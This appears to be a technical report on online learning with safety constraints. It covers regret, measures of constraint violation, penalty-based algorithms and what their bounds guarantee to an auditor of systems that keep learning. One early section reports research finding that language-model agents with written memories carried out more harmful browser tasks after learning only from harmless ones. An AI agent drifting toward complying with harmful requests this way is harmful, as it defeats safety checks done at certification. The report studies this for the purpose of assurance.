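# Online learning with long-term and per-round safety constraints, and what they guarantee to an auditor

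## The learner, the constraint and the ways to count violations

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies decisions made one after another. A learner picks an action, observes the resulting loss and picks again, using everything it has seen so far. Examples include spending an advertising budget over a day and managing the power of a wireless network. Researchers compare the learner's total loss with that of a good fixed action, without assuming that the future will resemble the past.

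Constrained online learning adds a limit on the learner's actions, such as a cap on spending or risk. The learner starts without knowing the costs, and often without knowing the limit, so a theorem needs a definition of respecting the limit that applies while the learner is still finding out what it is. Many results allow breaches in individual rounds but guarantee that their total stays small over a long run. Others guarantee that no breach happens in any round. Both kinds of guarantee apply to the learning rule, the fixed procedure that chooses the next action from everything observed so far. The policy, meaning the behaviour that this procedure produces at a given moment, may change in every round without invalidating the proof.

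### Policies that change after the test

A frozen policy is easier to audit than one that keeps learning. *Position* (2026), which argues for letting deployed reinforcement learning systems keep learning, concedes that people can test a fixed policy exhaustively, catalogue its failures and work out limits on its performance before anyone relies on it. But the paper argues that when conditions change, a frozen policy either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks.

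Learning after deployment can also make an agent less safe, even when it learns only from harmless tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied language-model agents that keep a written memory. The agent writes a short note after each task and adds the three most relevant notes to its input for a new one. The model's weights never change. The researchers measured the attack success rate, roughly the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out, before and after the agents built up memories from harmless tasks. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, the rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, though on one benchmark most of the rises were only two or three points. In a second experiment, where the memory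 kept growing during use, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 51 per cent. It was 38 per cent when the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, so the content of the notes seems to be the cause.

GPT-4o also did the grading, and these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact effect sizes deserve little weight, but their direction is harder to dismiss. An auditor who certified any of these agents on the first day would have certified a policy that the agent soon stopped using.

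The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point about robots that learn. A safety claim holds only for a particular policy, robot and set of operating conditions. After each update, the operator must work out which checks to repeat, and test the new policy together with its monitor and fallback. This is feasible for a robot that is updated monthly, but not for a learner that updates after every action, unless the auditor can check something that the updates don't change.

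Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements, whenever someone modifies it substantially. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives an exception for systems that continue to learn: changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the initial assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds the condition that the initial assessment covered those changes. A later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended Article 43, and the Commission notes that its page still carries the older wording. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by a Slovenian regulator, the rules for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. Although a provider cannot list in advance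 every policy that a learner might reach, it can write down the learning rule, and a theorem about that rule would cover all of those policies. Article 43 does not settle whether an assessor should accept such a theorem as evidence.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) takes another approach to the same goal. The auditor uses a finite sample of a model's outputs to look for the class of updates that would preserve the audited property. This helps if the owner then makes only updates in that class. But when a learner's next update depends on data that nobody has seen yet, the auditor has no list of updates to inspect, and the update rule is almost the only thing that stays fixed.

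### The repeated game

Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, use the standard model, a game of T rounds. In round t, the learner chooses an action x_t from a set K, and the environment then reveals a loss function f_t and a constraint function g_t. The learner incurs the loss f_t(x_t) and satisfies the constraint if g_t(x_t) ≤ 0.

The constraint value has a size as well as a sign. In *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, Aggarwal (2026) interprets it as net consumption, the resources the action used minus the allowance for that round. A value of −3 means the action used three units less than the allowance, and +3 means it used three units more. If there are several constraints, g_t can stand for the largest of them, because the maximum of convex functions is convex (*Online Learning*, 2019). An upper bound on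 the largest value is also an upper bound on each of the others.

The learner commits to x_t before it sees f_t or g_t, and the environment may even choose them after seeing x_t. The environment may be a market, a crowd of users or an opponent trying to make the learner fail, and the theorems have to hold in all these cases. A learner with no prior information about the constraint may therefore break it in the first round, whatever its learning rule. Guarantees of safety in every round require some prior knowledge, such as an opening action that the designer knows to be safe.

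The mathematics needs some regularity.

- The set K is convex: it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Its diameter D is the largest distance between two of its points.
- The functions f_t and g_t are convex, which means that a straight line between two points of the graph never runs below the graph. For a smooth function this is the same as f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for all x and y, where ∇f(x) is the gradient, the vector of slopes at x. The tangent at any point lies below the function.
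- The functions have Lipschitz constant G: moving the action by a distance d changes the loss or the constraint value by at most G·d. Gradients then have length at most G.

Convexity is a strong assumption, and the language-model agents above don't come close to satisfying it when described by their weights or memories. The theory applies to them only where the decision can be rewritten in a convex form, such as choosing a single threshold or a mixture of a few fixed policies.

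From here on, the report uses an example small enough to work out by hand. In each of T = 1,000 rounds, the learner picks a number x from 0 to 1, the loss is −x, and the constraint is x − 1/2 ≤ 0. We can think of x as the speed of a machine, where faster is better and the limit is one half. In this example, D = 1 and G = 1.

In the game as described, the learner sees both functions in full after it acts. Often, though, it has only bandit feedback, which means it sees only the outcome, usually a noisy one, of the action it took. A doctor who gives a patient one dose, for example, never learns what another dose would have done. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* introduced this idea for convex losses. Its learner plays a random point close to its intended action and estimates the slope of the loss from the single value it observes. It picks its intended actions from a slightly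 shrunken copy of the set so that the random points stay inside the original. Because the learner randomizes its actions, the paper's theorem bounds its regret in expectation.

### Regret and online gradient descent

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a comparator u, a fixed action chosen in hindsight:

R_T(u) = Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ f_t(u), with both sums over the rounds t = 1, …, T.

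If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss per round approaches that of the comparator u or falls below it. When the environment reacts to the learner, regret measures the learner against u on the functions that the environment actually produced. Aggarwal states that the comparison leaves out the functions that would have come up had the learner played u all along. A trading system whose own orders move the market can therefore have low regret and still do far worse than a steady strategy would have done.

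Regret under a constraint depends on which fixed actions may serve as comparators. The usual choice is a round-wise feasible action, one that satisfies the constraint in every round. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) traces the reason to a 2009 theorem by Mannor and colleagues. They showed that if the comparator only has to satisfy the constraint in total over the run, no learner can keep both its regret and its total violation growing more slowly than T. When the constraints are independent random draws from one distribution, Yu and colleagues can allow any comparator that satisfies the constraint on average over that distribution. This larger set of comparators makes a regret bound stronger but harder to prove. In the running example the constraint never changes, so both definitions allow the same actions, and the best comparator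 is u = 1/2.

The obvious learning rule, which is to play the action that would have done best so far, fails on a simple example in *Online Learning*. Actions x lie between −1 and 1, and the loss in round t is z_t·x, where z_t is −0.5 in the first round and then alternates between 1 and −1. From the second round on, the best action so far is always the end of the interval where the next loss is highest. The learner therefore incurs a loss of 1 in each of these rounds, while the fixed action 0 incurs none.

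Online gradient descent is more cautious. It takes a small step against the gradient of the loss it has just seen, and if the step lands outside K it goes to the nearest point of K, an operation with the name of projection. With Π for the projection and η > 0 for the step size, the rule is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − η ∇f_t(x_t) ).

The proof that this works takes a few lines. Fix any u in K. Projecting onto K never increases the distance to a point of K, so expanding the square gives

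‖x_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖x_t − u‖² − 2η ∇f_t(x_t)·(x_t − u) + η²G².

Convexity gives f_t(x_t) − f_t(u) ≤ ∇f_t(x_t)·(x_t − u). Put the two together and add up over all rounds. The squared distances cancel in pairs, all but the first and the last, and what remains is

R_T(u) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The step size η = D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal and gives R_T(u) ≤ DG√T. Regret is bounded because the learner starts at most a distance D from u, and whenever its loss exceeds u's by more than a small amount, its next step brings it closer to u. The argument does not depend on where the losses come from.

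With D = G = 1, the bound is 31.6 over a thousand rounds, or about 0.03 per round. Over a million rounds it is 1,000, or 0.001 per round. The learner must know T in advance to set the step size above. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), another textbook, instead uses the shrinking steps D/(G√t) and gets a bound of (3/2)·DG√T for every T. A guarantee like this, which holds at every round without advance knowledge of T, is called anytime. The bound is 50% larger here, but it suits an auditor who may want to look at the record on any day.

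In the worst case, every learning rule has regret of at least a constant times √T. The textbook's argument is easiest with actions between −1 and 1. If a fair coin decides in each round whether the loss of action x is x or −x, every learner has an expected total loss of zero, because it can't predict the coin. But the better of the two fixed actions −1 and 1, chosen in hindsight, has an average total loss of about −√(2T/π). The learner's expected regret is therefore about √(2T/π), which is 25 for a thousand rounds.

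Papers state such results in O-notation. For large T, O(√T) means at most some constant times √T, and Ω(√T) means at least some constant times √T. Õ(√T) is like O(√T) but also ignores logarithmic factors. A bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T. The notation omits constants, but they matter. For example, a violation bound of 20√T is O(√T), and at T = 1,000 it is about 632. In the running example, the learner can overspend by at most 500 in that time, by playing 1 in every round, so the bound guarantees nothing.

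In that example, a designer who knows the constraint can run gradient descent with K set to the interval from 0 to 1/2. Starting from 0, the learner reaches 1/2 in 32 steps and stays there, with a regret of about 8.2 (the bound is 15.8) and no violation. If the learner runs on the whole interval from 0 to 1 and ignores the constraint, it moves to 1 and exceeds the limit by 1/2 in nearly every round. Its regret against u = 1/2 is then about −484. Such a large negative regret comes from breaking the constraint rather than from skill, so in the constrained problem a regret figure is nearly useless without a violation figure next to it.

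So projection is enough if the designer knows the permitted set in advance and can project onto it with little computation. The original concern was the computation needed in each round. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, gave the example of sets of matrices where every projection requires a full eigen-decomposition. They let the learner play in a simple ball around the permitted set and required only that the constraint values sum to at most zero over the run. They called this online learning with long-term constraints. One use they mention is training where the end product is the average of all the actions. If the values of a convex constraint g average to at most zero, the average action satisfies g, so breaches in individual rounds do no harm in this use.

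A deployed system is different because each action has its effect when the learner takes it. Whether a surplus on Tuesday makes up for a breach on Monday depends on what the constraint represents, so the theory uses several measures of violation.

### Four ways to count violations

The constraint value in round t is v_t = g_t(x_t). The positive part of a number a, written [a]_+, is a if a > 0 and zero otherwise.

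Terminal violation is the positive part of the sum over the whole run, [Σ v_t]_+, so savings in any round can cancel overspends in any other. Budget violation is the largest total overspend over any interval of consecutive rounds, or zero if no interval has one. Savings still cancel overspends inside an interval, but the interval can start after earlier savings and so exclude them. Hard violation is the sum of the positive parts, Σ [v_t]_+, so savings never cancel overspends. Per-round safety is a yes-or-no property that holds only if v_t ≤ 0 in every round.

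The three sums stand in a fixed order on every run:

terminal violation ≤ budget violation ≤ hard violation.

The left inequality holds because the whole run is an interval. The right one holds because dropping the negative terms from an interval's sum cannot lower it, and neither can adding the positive terms from outside the interval. A single round is also an interval, so budget violation is at least as large as the worst single overspend. A budget violation of exactly zero, a hard violation of exactly zero and per-round safety are therefore equivalent, and each is much stronger than a terminal violation of zero.

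The running example shows how far apart the measures can lie.

| Actions over 1,000 rounds | Regret against 1/2 | Terminal | Budget | Hard | Safe in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 and 1 in alternation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 250 | no |
| 0 for 500 rounds, then 1 for 500 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 | no |
| always 1 | −500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | no |
| always 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

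In this example, the regret against 1/2 is the negative of the sum of the constraint values. Zero regret therefore means the values sum to zero, and anyone who checks only regret and terminal violation cannot tell the first three learners apart. One of them never exceeds the limit. Another exceeds it every second round and offsets the excess immediately. The learner in the third row stays within the limit for half the run, then exceeds it in 500 consecutive rounds.

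The third row should worry an auditor most. The running total is −250 after 500 rounds and returns to zero only at the end, so the terminal violation is zero after every round. Checking more often therefore does not help, and even an anytime bound on terminal violation would not reveal the problem. Budget violation does reveal it, because the total over rounds 501 to 1,000 is 250.

Computing budget violation from its definition would mean going through about half a million intervals for T = 1,000. A simple recursion does it in one pass. Start from Γ_0 = 0 and set

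Γ_t = max(0, Γ_{t-1} + g_t(x_t)).

The largest value that Γ reaches is the budget violation. Suppose that Γ_{t-1} is the largest total over intervals ending at round t−1, or zero if all of those totals are negative. An interval ending at round t is either round t alone or an interval ending at t−1 with round t added. The largest of their totals is v_t + Γ_{t-1}, and its positive part is Γ_t. By induction, the same description holds for Γ at every round, so the maximum over all t covers every interval. For the alternating learner, Γ runs 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and so on. In the third row of the table, it stays at zero for 500 rounds and then rises by 0.5 per round to 250.

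Aggarwal interprets the recursion physically, using a reserve such as a battery that covers every overspend. The battery has capacity R and starts full, and every saving recharges it up to at most R. The gap between R and the current charge follows the recursion for Γ_t exactly, and the battery meets every demand if and only if R is at least the budget violation. The alternating learner needs a capacity of only 0.5. The learner in the third row needs 250, even though it saved 250 beforehand, because a full battery cannot store the savings.

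This gives a practical test for choosing a measure. If a real reserve, such as a battery or a line of credit, can cover breaches, budget violation is the quantity to bound, and the bound gives the reserve size the operator needs. Terminal violation fits only where the account is settled once, at the end, with no limit on borrowing or storing before then. Aggarwal accepts that budget violation is the wrong measure where later restraint can't repair the damage from a breach, as with an overdose. Such cases need at least a bound on hard violation, and people usually want per-round safety. A bound on hard violation doesn't distinguish many slight breaches from a few grave ones, and finding how many bad rounds it permits takes a separate calculation. Bounds on hard violation also worsen the most when the learner sees only noisy constraint values.

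The abbreviation CCV, for cumulative constraint violation, means hard violation in several of the papers and terminal violation in Aggarwal. An O(√T) bound on CCV may therefore exclude the behaviour in the third row of the table or permit it, so readers should check the definitions before comparing results.

### Sure, high-probability and expected guarantees

Bounds differ in what they count and in how certain they are to hold. A bound holds surely if it holds for every sequence of functions that meets the assumptions, as the bound DG√T for online gradient descent does. When observations are noisy, constraints are random or the learner randomises, sure bounds are often unattainable, and the theorem is then stated in terms of probabilities.

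A high-probability guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a number such as 0.05. For per-round safety, it matters whether δ applies to each round or to the whole run. A learner that is safe with probability 0.999 in each of 1,000 independent rounds has a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach. A useful guarantee of per-round safety bounds the chance of any breach over the whole run.

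A guarantee in expectation bounds the average over many hypothetical runs, but the auditor has to answer for one run. Suppose the learner in the running example randomly picks one action before it starts and plays it in all 1,000 rounds, choosing 1 with probability 0.06 and 1/2 otherwise. Its expected hard violation is 30, slightly below √1,000, but its actual hard violation is 500 in 6% of runs.

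Markov's inequality converts a bound on an expectation into a probabilistic bound on a single run. If a quantity is never negative and has expectation at most B, it exceeds B/δ with probability at most δ. An expected violation of at most 30 therefore implies a violation of at most 600 with probability at least 95 per cent, which is no information for a run of 1,000 rounds where the largest possible violation is 500. The same limitation applies to Aggarwal's battery. The identity between reserve and budget violation holds on every run, but a bound on the expected budget violation bounds only the expected size of the reserve, so a battery of that size may run out.

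It also matters whether the positive part is taken before or after averaging over runs. Yu and colleagues, in their setting with random constraints, define violation as the signed sum Σ g_t(x_t). In the running example, a learner that tosses a coin at the start and then plays either 1 throughout or 0 throughout has an expected sum of zero, yet half of its runs overspend by 500. The runs that underspend cancel the runs that overspend, which none of the measures in the table allows. Aggarwal avoids this by taking the maximum over intervals on each run before averaging.

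High-probability bounds avoid both problems. Markov's inequality gives one by multiplying an expected bound by 1/δ, which is 1,000 for δ = 0.001. A direct proof can often replace that factor with one that depends on log(1/δ), which is about 7. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) lists bounding regret and violation together with high probability as an open problem when the constraints are independent random draws. In the same month, Yu and colleagues presented a learner that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has O(√T) regret and Õ(√T) violation under such constraints. They also credit a 2017 algorithm by Yu and others with high-probability bounds, under the extra assumption that some action satisfies the constraint by a margin. The newer algorithm takes δ as an input and uses it to set its internal weights, so an auditor who wants a stricter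 confidence level must specify it before the run begins.

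## Charging the learner a price for past violations

When projecting onto the permitted set takes too much computation or the set is unknown, the main family of long-term methods charges the learner for breaking the constraint. These methods add to the loss a charge equal to a price times the constraint value. The learner runs gradient descent on the sum and projects only onto the simple set K. The methods differ in how they set the price, which determines how much violation they can rule out.

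### Why a fixed price fails

Suppose the price is a constant p, and the learner runs gradient descent on f_t(x) + p[g(x)]_+. In the running example this is −x + p[x − 1/2]_+. If p is above 1, the sum is lowest at 1/2 and the learner settles near the limit. If p is below 1, the sum is lowest at 1 and the hard violation comes close to 500. To choose p, the designer therefore has to know how much the learner gains by breaking the limit.

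For some constraints, no price is high enough to make the learner comply. The speed limit can also be written as [x − 1/2]_+² ≤ 0, which permits exactly the same speeds. For any price p of at least 1, the sum of the loss and the penalty is then lowest at x = 1/2 + 1/(2p), where the learner violates the constraint by 1/(4p²) in every round. At p = 2, the learner settles at 0.75, and its violations add up to about 62 over a thousand rounds. The total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

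Mahdavi and colleagues prove the general statement. For every constant p there are losses and a constraint for which gradient descent has either regret or violation proportional to T. A short calculation shows where the trouble comes from. The gradients of the combined loss have length at most (1 + p)G, and a comparator u that satisfies the constraint pays no charge. With V for the hard violation, the bound for online gradient descent becomes

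R_T(u) + pV ≤ (1 + p)DG√T.

This would bound V by a multiple of √T if regret could not be negative. But a learner that breaks the limit can have a much lower loss than u, so its regret can fall as low as −DGT. The inequality then allows a violation of about DGT/p. A higher p reduces this figure but raises the bound on regret. A designer who knows T could choose p = T^(1/4) and get bounds of order T^(3/4) on both, so the theorem is an objection only to prices that don't depend on T. Negative regret can also offset violation in all the methods below, which deal with this by raising the price as violations accumulate.

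### A price that rises with violation

The rule of Mahdavi and colleagues updates the price p_t after every round, along with the action:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − η(∇f_t(x_t) + p_t∇g(x_t)) )

p_{t+1} = [ p_t + η(g(x_t) − c·p_t) ]_+

The price starts at zero, rises after a round that exceeds the limit, and falls after a round that stays under it. It is therefore a running balance of past violations, which the algorithm uses to weight the constraint. The term c·p_t shrinks the price slightly each round to keep it from growing without bound, because a very high price would produce huge gradients and erratic actions.

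For the running example with T = 1,000, the theorem's settings are η = 0.02 and c = 0.08. The learner starts at 0, speeds up by 0.02 per round, and incurs no penalty until it exceeds the limit.

| Round | Action | Constraint value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 27 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 28 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 29 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.0012 |
| 30 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.0024 |
| 53 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
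| 149 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 239 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.39 |

Between rounds 28 and 29, for example, the price rises by 0.02 × (0.04 − 0.08 × 0.0004), or about 0.0008. The learner starts to slow only when the price passes 1, because one unit of speed is worth exactly 1. By then it has run at full speed for almost a hundred rounds. The price is still 1.39 when the speed falls back to the limit of 0.5, so the learner overshoots and slows to about 0.2 near round 306. Its speed then swings above and below 0.58 by shrinking amounts. It would eventually settle there rather than at 0.5, because at a price of 1 the leak cancels an overspend of 0.08 per round. The terminal violation over the whole run is about 106.

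The proof applies the argument for gradient descent twice, once to the actions and once to the prices, which take gradient steps upwards on the same combined function. For every fixed test price q ≥ 0, adding the two results gives

R_T(u) + q Σ g(x_t) − q²(cT + 1/η)/2 ≤ C√T,

where C depends only on the constants of the problem. Let V now be the terminal violation. The choice of q that makes the left side largest turns the inequality into

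R_T(u) + V²/(2(cT + 1/η)) ≤ C√T.

The squared term is never negative, so regret is at most C√T. To bound the violation, we substitute the lowest possible regret, which is about −T. Both η and c are of order 1/√T, so the denominator is of order √T. V² is therefore at most of order T·√T, and V is at most of order T^(3/4). In the running example, the bounds are 50 for regret and 378 for terminal violation.

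A variant reduces the terminal violation to zero by running the same rule on the tighter constraint g(x) + bT^(−1/4) ≤ 0, for a suitable constant b. The tightening adds up to bT^(3/4) over the run, enough to offset the largest violation the bound allows. But the regret bound rises to order T^(3/4), and the constraint must have a slope bounded away from zero at the edge of the tightened set.

### Slater's condition and its cost

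Slater's condition is the assumption that some action z satisfies every constraint with a positive margin ε. It limits the price needed to deter violations. Moving from the best permitted action to z increases the loss but gains ε of slack, so any price above the loss difference divided by ε outweighs the benefit of violating. In the running example, z = 0 has margin 1/2 and its loss is 1/2 higher than that of the best permitted action, so the ratio is 1, which is the price at which the learner turned back in the table. The squared constraint [x − 1/2]_+² is never negative, so no action satisfies it with a margin, and no finite price was enough.

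With this assumption and a fixed, known constraint, the violation need not grow with T at all. Yu and Neely (2016), in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*, whose journal version appeared in 2020, scale the constraint by γ = T^(1/4) and keep a balance Q:

Q_{t+1} = max{ −γg(x_t), Q_t + γg(x_t) }.

The next action is the x in K that minimises

∇f_t(x_t)·x + (Q_{t+1} + γg(x_t))·γg(x) + α‖x − x_t‖².

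The first term is the slope of the latest loss, the second is the penalty for violation, and the third keeps the action from changing abruptly. The weight α is of order √T.

Every update raises Q by at least γg(x_t). The total overspend over any interval is therefore at most Q/γ, with Q taken at the interval's end. The paper states its bound for the whole run, but this argument also covers budget violation, and so excludes a learner that saves first and overspends later. What remains is to keep Q small, and Slater's condition enters here. Because x_{t+1} minimises the expression above, its value there is no higher than at z, where the charge is negative and proportional to ε. Yu and Neely deduce that

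change in Q²/2 ≤ C√T − γεQ.

Once Q exceeds C√T/(γε), it has to fall, and it can't climb much beyond that level because each update is small. Dividing by γ a second time gives a violation of about C/ε, since γ² equals √T. If |g| is at most M, the full bound is

2M + ( (G² + 1)D²/2 + 2M² + 2GD )/ε.

For the running example this bound is 8, whether the run lasts a thousand rounds or a billion. Lowering the speed limit makes the bound larger, because the margin of the action 0 equals the limit. At a limit of 0.05 the bound is 98. At 0.005 it is 998, more than the total violation of 995 that the learner could accumulate in a thousand rounds by always playing 1. The algorithm never uses ε, so an operator can run it without knowing the margin, but an auditor has to find a margin to calculate the bound.

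If T is unknown, the operator can use the doubling trick, which restarts the rule for runs of 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. Each restart may add another constant to the violation bound, so the bound grows like log T. In a simulation with 5,000 rounds and three random linear constraints, Yu and Neely found that their rule had similar regret to Mahdavi and colleagues' rule and violated the constraints less. The method requires knowing g before acting, so its only advantage over projection is that it saves computation.

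Neely and Yu (2017), in *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints*, took up constraints that change from round to round and become visible only after the learner has acted. Their method, drift-plus-penalty, comes from the control of queues in networks. The drift is the change in Q²/2 and the penalty is the weighted loss, and each action minimises an upper bound on their sum. In practice the learner computes

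W∇f_t(x_t) + Q∇g_t(x_t),

takes a step against it and projects onto K. It then adds to Q the value that the tangent line of g_t predicts at the new action, and resets Q to zero if the result is negative. The weight W is about √T.

The regret bound of order √T requires only that the comparator satisfy the constraint in every round. The violation bound assumes that some action z has g_t(z) ≤ −ε in every round. This is natural where the learner can always do nothing, such as sending no power through a transmitter. The balance then stays below θ√T, where θ grows like 1/ε. The violation bound, as stated, also contains θ², so it grows like √T/ε² as the margin ε shrinks. An assessor would have to vouch for the margin in rounds that haven't happened yet, which is much harder than checking one fixed constraint.

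### One inequality for regret and hard violation

Until 2024, the best bound on hard violation with √T regret, for arbitrarily changing constraints and without Slater's condition, was of order T^(3/4). *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) lowered it to √T log T. The learner starts anywhere in K with a balance of Q_0 = 0. It uses the scale s = 1/(2GD), the rate a = 1/(2√T) and a potential that turns the balance into a penalty, Φ(q) = e^(aq) − 1. The price is the slope of the potential, Φ′(q) = a·e^(aq). Each round then has five steps.

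1. Play x_t and observe f_t and g_t.
2. Replace negative constraint values by zero and scale both functions, which gives F_t = s·f_t and H_t = s·[g_t]_+.
3. Update the violation balance: Q_t = Q_{t−1} + H_t(x_t).
4. Compute the gradient ∇_t at x_t of the combined loss F_t(x) + Φ′(Q_t)·H_t(x).
5. Set x_{t+1} = Π(x_t − η_t∇_t), where η_t is D/√2 divided by the square root of the sum of all squared gradient lengths so far.

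The balance never falls, because step 2 discards savings. It equals s times the hard violation so far. The last line uses the step size from AdaGrad, a version of gradient descent that sets its step sizes using the gradients so far. AdaGrad's regret is at most √2·D times the square root of the sum of the squared gradient lengths.

The analysis begins with the potential. Since Φ is convex, one round changes it by

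Φ(Q_t) − Φ(Q_{t−1}) ≤ Φ′(Q_t)·H_t(x_t).

The right side is the charge that the learner pays in round t. A round-wise feasible comparator u pays nothing, because H_t(u) = 0. Now add the loss difference F_t(x_t) − F_t(u) to both sides and sum over the rounds. Write R for the regret on the scaled losses F and R′ for the regret on the combined losses. Then

Φ(Q_t) + R ≤ R′.

The learner runs AdaGrad on the combined losses, so AdaGrad's guarantee bounds R′. The combined gradient in round τ has length at most (1 + Φ′(Q_τ))/(2D). The price never falls, so its latest value is also its largest, and the guarantee becomes

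Φ(Q_t) + R ≤ √t + Φ′(Q_t)·√t.

With the exponential potential, Φ′(Q_t)·√t is at most half of e^(aQ_t), because a√t ≤ 1/2. Moving it to the left gives the inequality that yields both bounds:

R + e^(aQ_t)/2 ≤ √t + 1.

Dropping the exponential shows that R is at most √t + 1. Undoing the scaling multiplies this by 2GD, so the regret is at most 2GD(√t + 1) in every round t up to T. For the violation, note that the scaled losses of two actions differ by at most 1/2, so R is at least −t/2. Then e^(aQ_t) is at most 2(1 + 2t). Taking logarithms and undoing the scaling bounds the hard violation by

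4GD√T · ln(2(1 + 2T)).

Using an exponential penalty instead of a square improves on the T^(3/4) bound on violation. In both proofs, regret can be negative and of order T, which allows the penalty to be as large as order T. In the proof of Mahdavi and colleagues, the penalty grows with the square of the violation. Here it grows exponentially in the violation divided by √T, so the violation can reach only about √T times the logarithm of T.

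A related result by Sinha and Vaze supports this reading. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, a squared potential gives regret of order log T and violation of order √(T log T). If the regret against the best comparator is also nonnegative, the violation is only of order log T. The violation can therefore exceed that order only when the learner's total loss is lower than the best comparator's.

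### The bounds in numbers

The next table puts the constants of the running example into the four theorems. The learner could overspend by at most 500 in a thousand rounds and 500,000 in a million.

| Rule | Measure | Constraint | Slater's condition | Bound, T = 1,000 | Bound, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | terminal | fixed | no | 378 | 64,200 |
| Yu and Neely | terminal | fixed | yes | 8 | 8 |
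| Neely and Yu | terminal | changing | yes | 757 | 23,300 |
| Sinha and Vaze | hard | changing | no | 1,049 | 60,800 |

At 1,000 rounds, the two bounds for changing constraints exceed the largest possible violation and so guarantee nothing. Sinha and Vaze's bound drops below that maximum at about 6,700 rounds. The learner does not do much better than this bound on the running example, even though the bound covers a much harder problem. It plays 0, then 0.71, then 1, and turns back only if the price rises above 1. The price starts at 0.016 and reaches 1 only when the hard violation is 2√T·ln(4T), about half the bound. For T = 1,000 this is 525, more than the learner can accumulate in 1,000 rounds. It therefore plays 1 to the end, finishing with a price of 0.82 and a hard violation of 499.

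Some of this comes from the chosen settings. The proof also works if the learner gives the loss a weight of 1/√T instead of 1. This roughly doubles the regret bound but lowers the violation bound from 1,049 to 614. The learner then starts to respect the limit near round 177, after exceeding it by 88. Both versions have the same guarantee in O-notation, √T for regret and √T log T for violation, but only the version with the smaller weight ever respects the limit in a run of this length. An assessor should therefore ask for the constants and the planned length of the run, and calculate the bound.

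Each round requires only one gradient step and one projection onto K. Neely and Yu prove that one projection per round is also enough for their method, although Sinha and Vaze's comparison table lists it as having to solve a full convex optimisation problem each round.

### The fraud-detection experiment

Sinha and Vaze tried their rule on a public dataset of 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 (about 0.17%) were fraudulent. A classifier that approves everything would be right more than 99.8% of the time but catch no fraud, so accuracy is a poor target. They instead used the log-loss on legitimate transactions as the loss, which rises as the model gives those transactions a higher probability of fraud. The constraint value is the log-loss on fraudulent transactions, which is zero only if the model gives every fraud a probability of 1.

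The model was a neural network with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of ten units. It started from random weights, predicted each label before seeing it, and then updated its weights. The researchers varied the rate a to plot a curve of the trade-off between frauds caught and false alarms. The area under the curve was about 0.92, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the run they plot, the hard violation grew more slowly than the number of transactions.

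This is a good result for a network that learns from a single pass over the data, but it is not a test of the theorem. A neural network's losses are not convex in its weights, as the paper acknowledges, and the theorem fixes a at one value while the experiment varies it. The paper also assumes that some setting of the weights satisfies every constraint, on the grounds that very large networks can fit any data perfectly, but this network has only about 320 weights. The experiment does illustrate why dropping Slater's condition matters, because a log-loss is never negative, so no model could satisfy this constraint with a margin.

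### Random constraints without Slater's condition

The inequality of Sinha and Vaze requires a comparator that satisfies the constraint in every round, which is very restrictive when the constraints are random. Suppose a coin toss in each round sets the speed limit at 0.25 or 0.75. The action 0.5 satisfies the constraint on average, but only actions up to 0.25 always satisfy it. A regret bound against 0.25 would let the learner do worse than 0.5 by 0.25 per round indefinitely.

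The comparator 1/2 breaks the limit in about half the rounds and makes up for it in the others, so a learner competing with it has to count savings as well as overspends. Yu and colleagues therefore put the signed constraint value into the balance. They set the price p_t before the round's constraint appears, so the comparator's total charge is zero or less on average. But because the balance can now fall, the latest price may no longer be the largest, and the step that replaced every past price with the latest one fails.

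Earlier work on random constraints used Slater's condition at this point. Yu and colleagues attribute a violation bound of order √T/ε to a 2017 paper, in which the margin ε was the only thing that reduced the balance. Wei and others weakened the assumption in 2020 but still needed a limit on the prices the problem can require.

The new rule supplies the downward pull itself, by subtracting a regularizer r_t from the balance:

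Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(x_t) − r_t

r_t = 12γ_t M² + 4DG(S_t − S_{t−1})/p_t

Here S_t is the square root of the sum of all squared prices up to round t, γ_t is the rate of the exponential potential, and M again bounds |g_t|. The old argument could no longer control the term S_T. If we multiply r_t by the price p_t and sum over the run, the differences S_t − S_{t−1} telescope to 4DG·S_T. Half of this cancels the uncontrolled term, and the other half absorbs an error in the estimate of the potential's growth.

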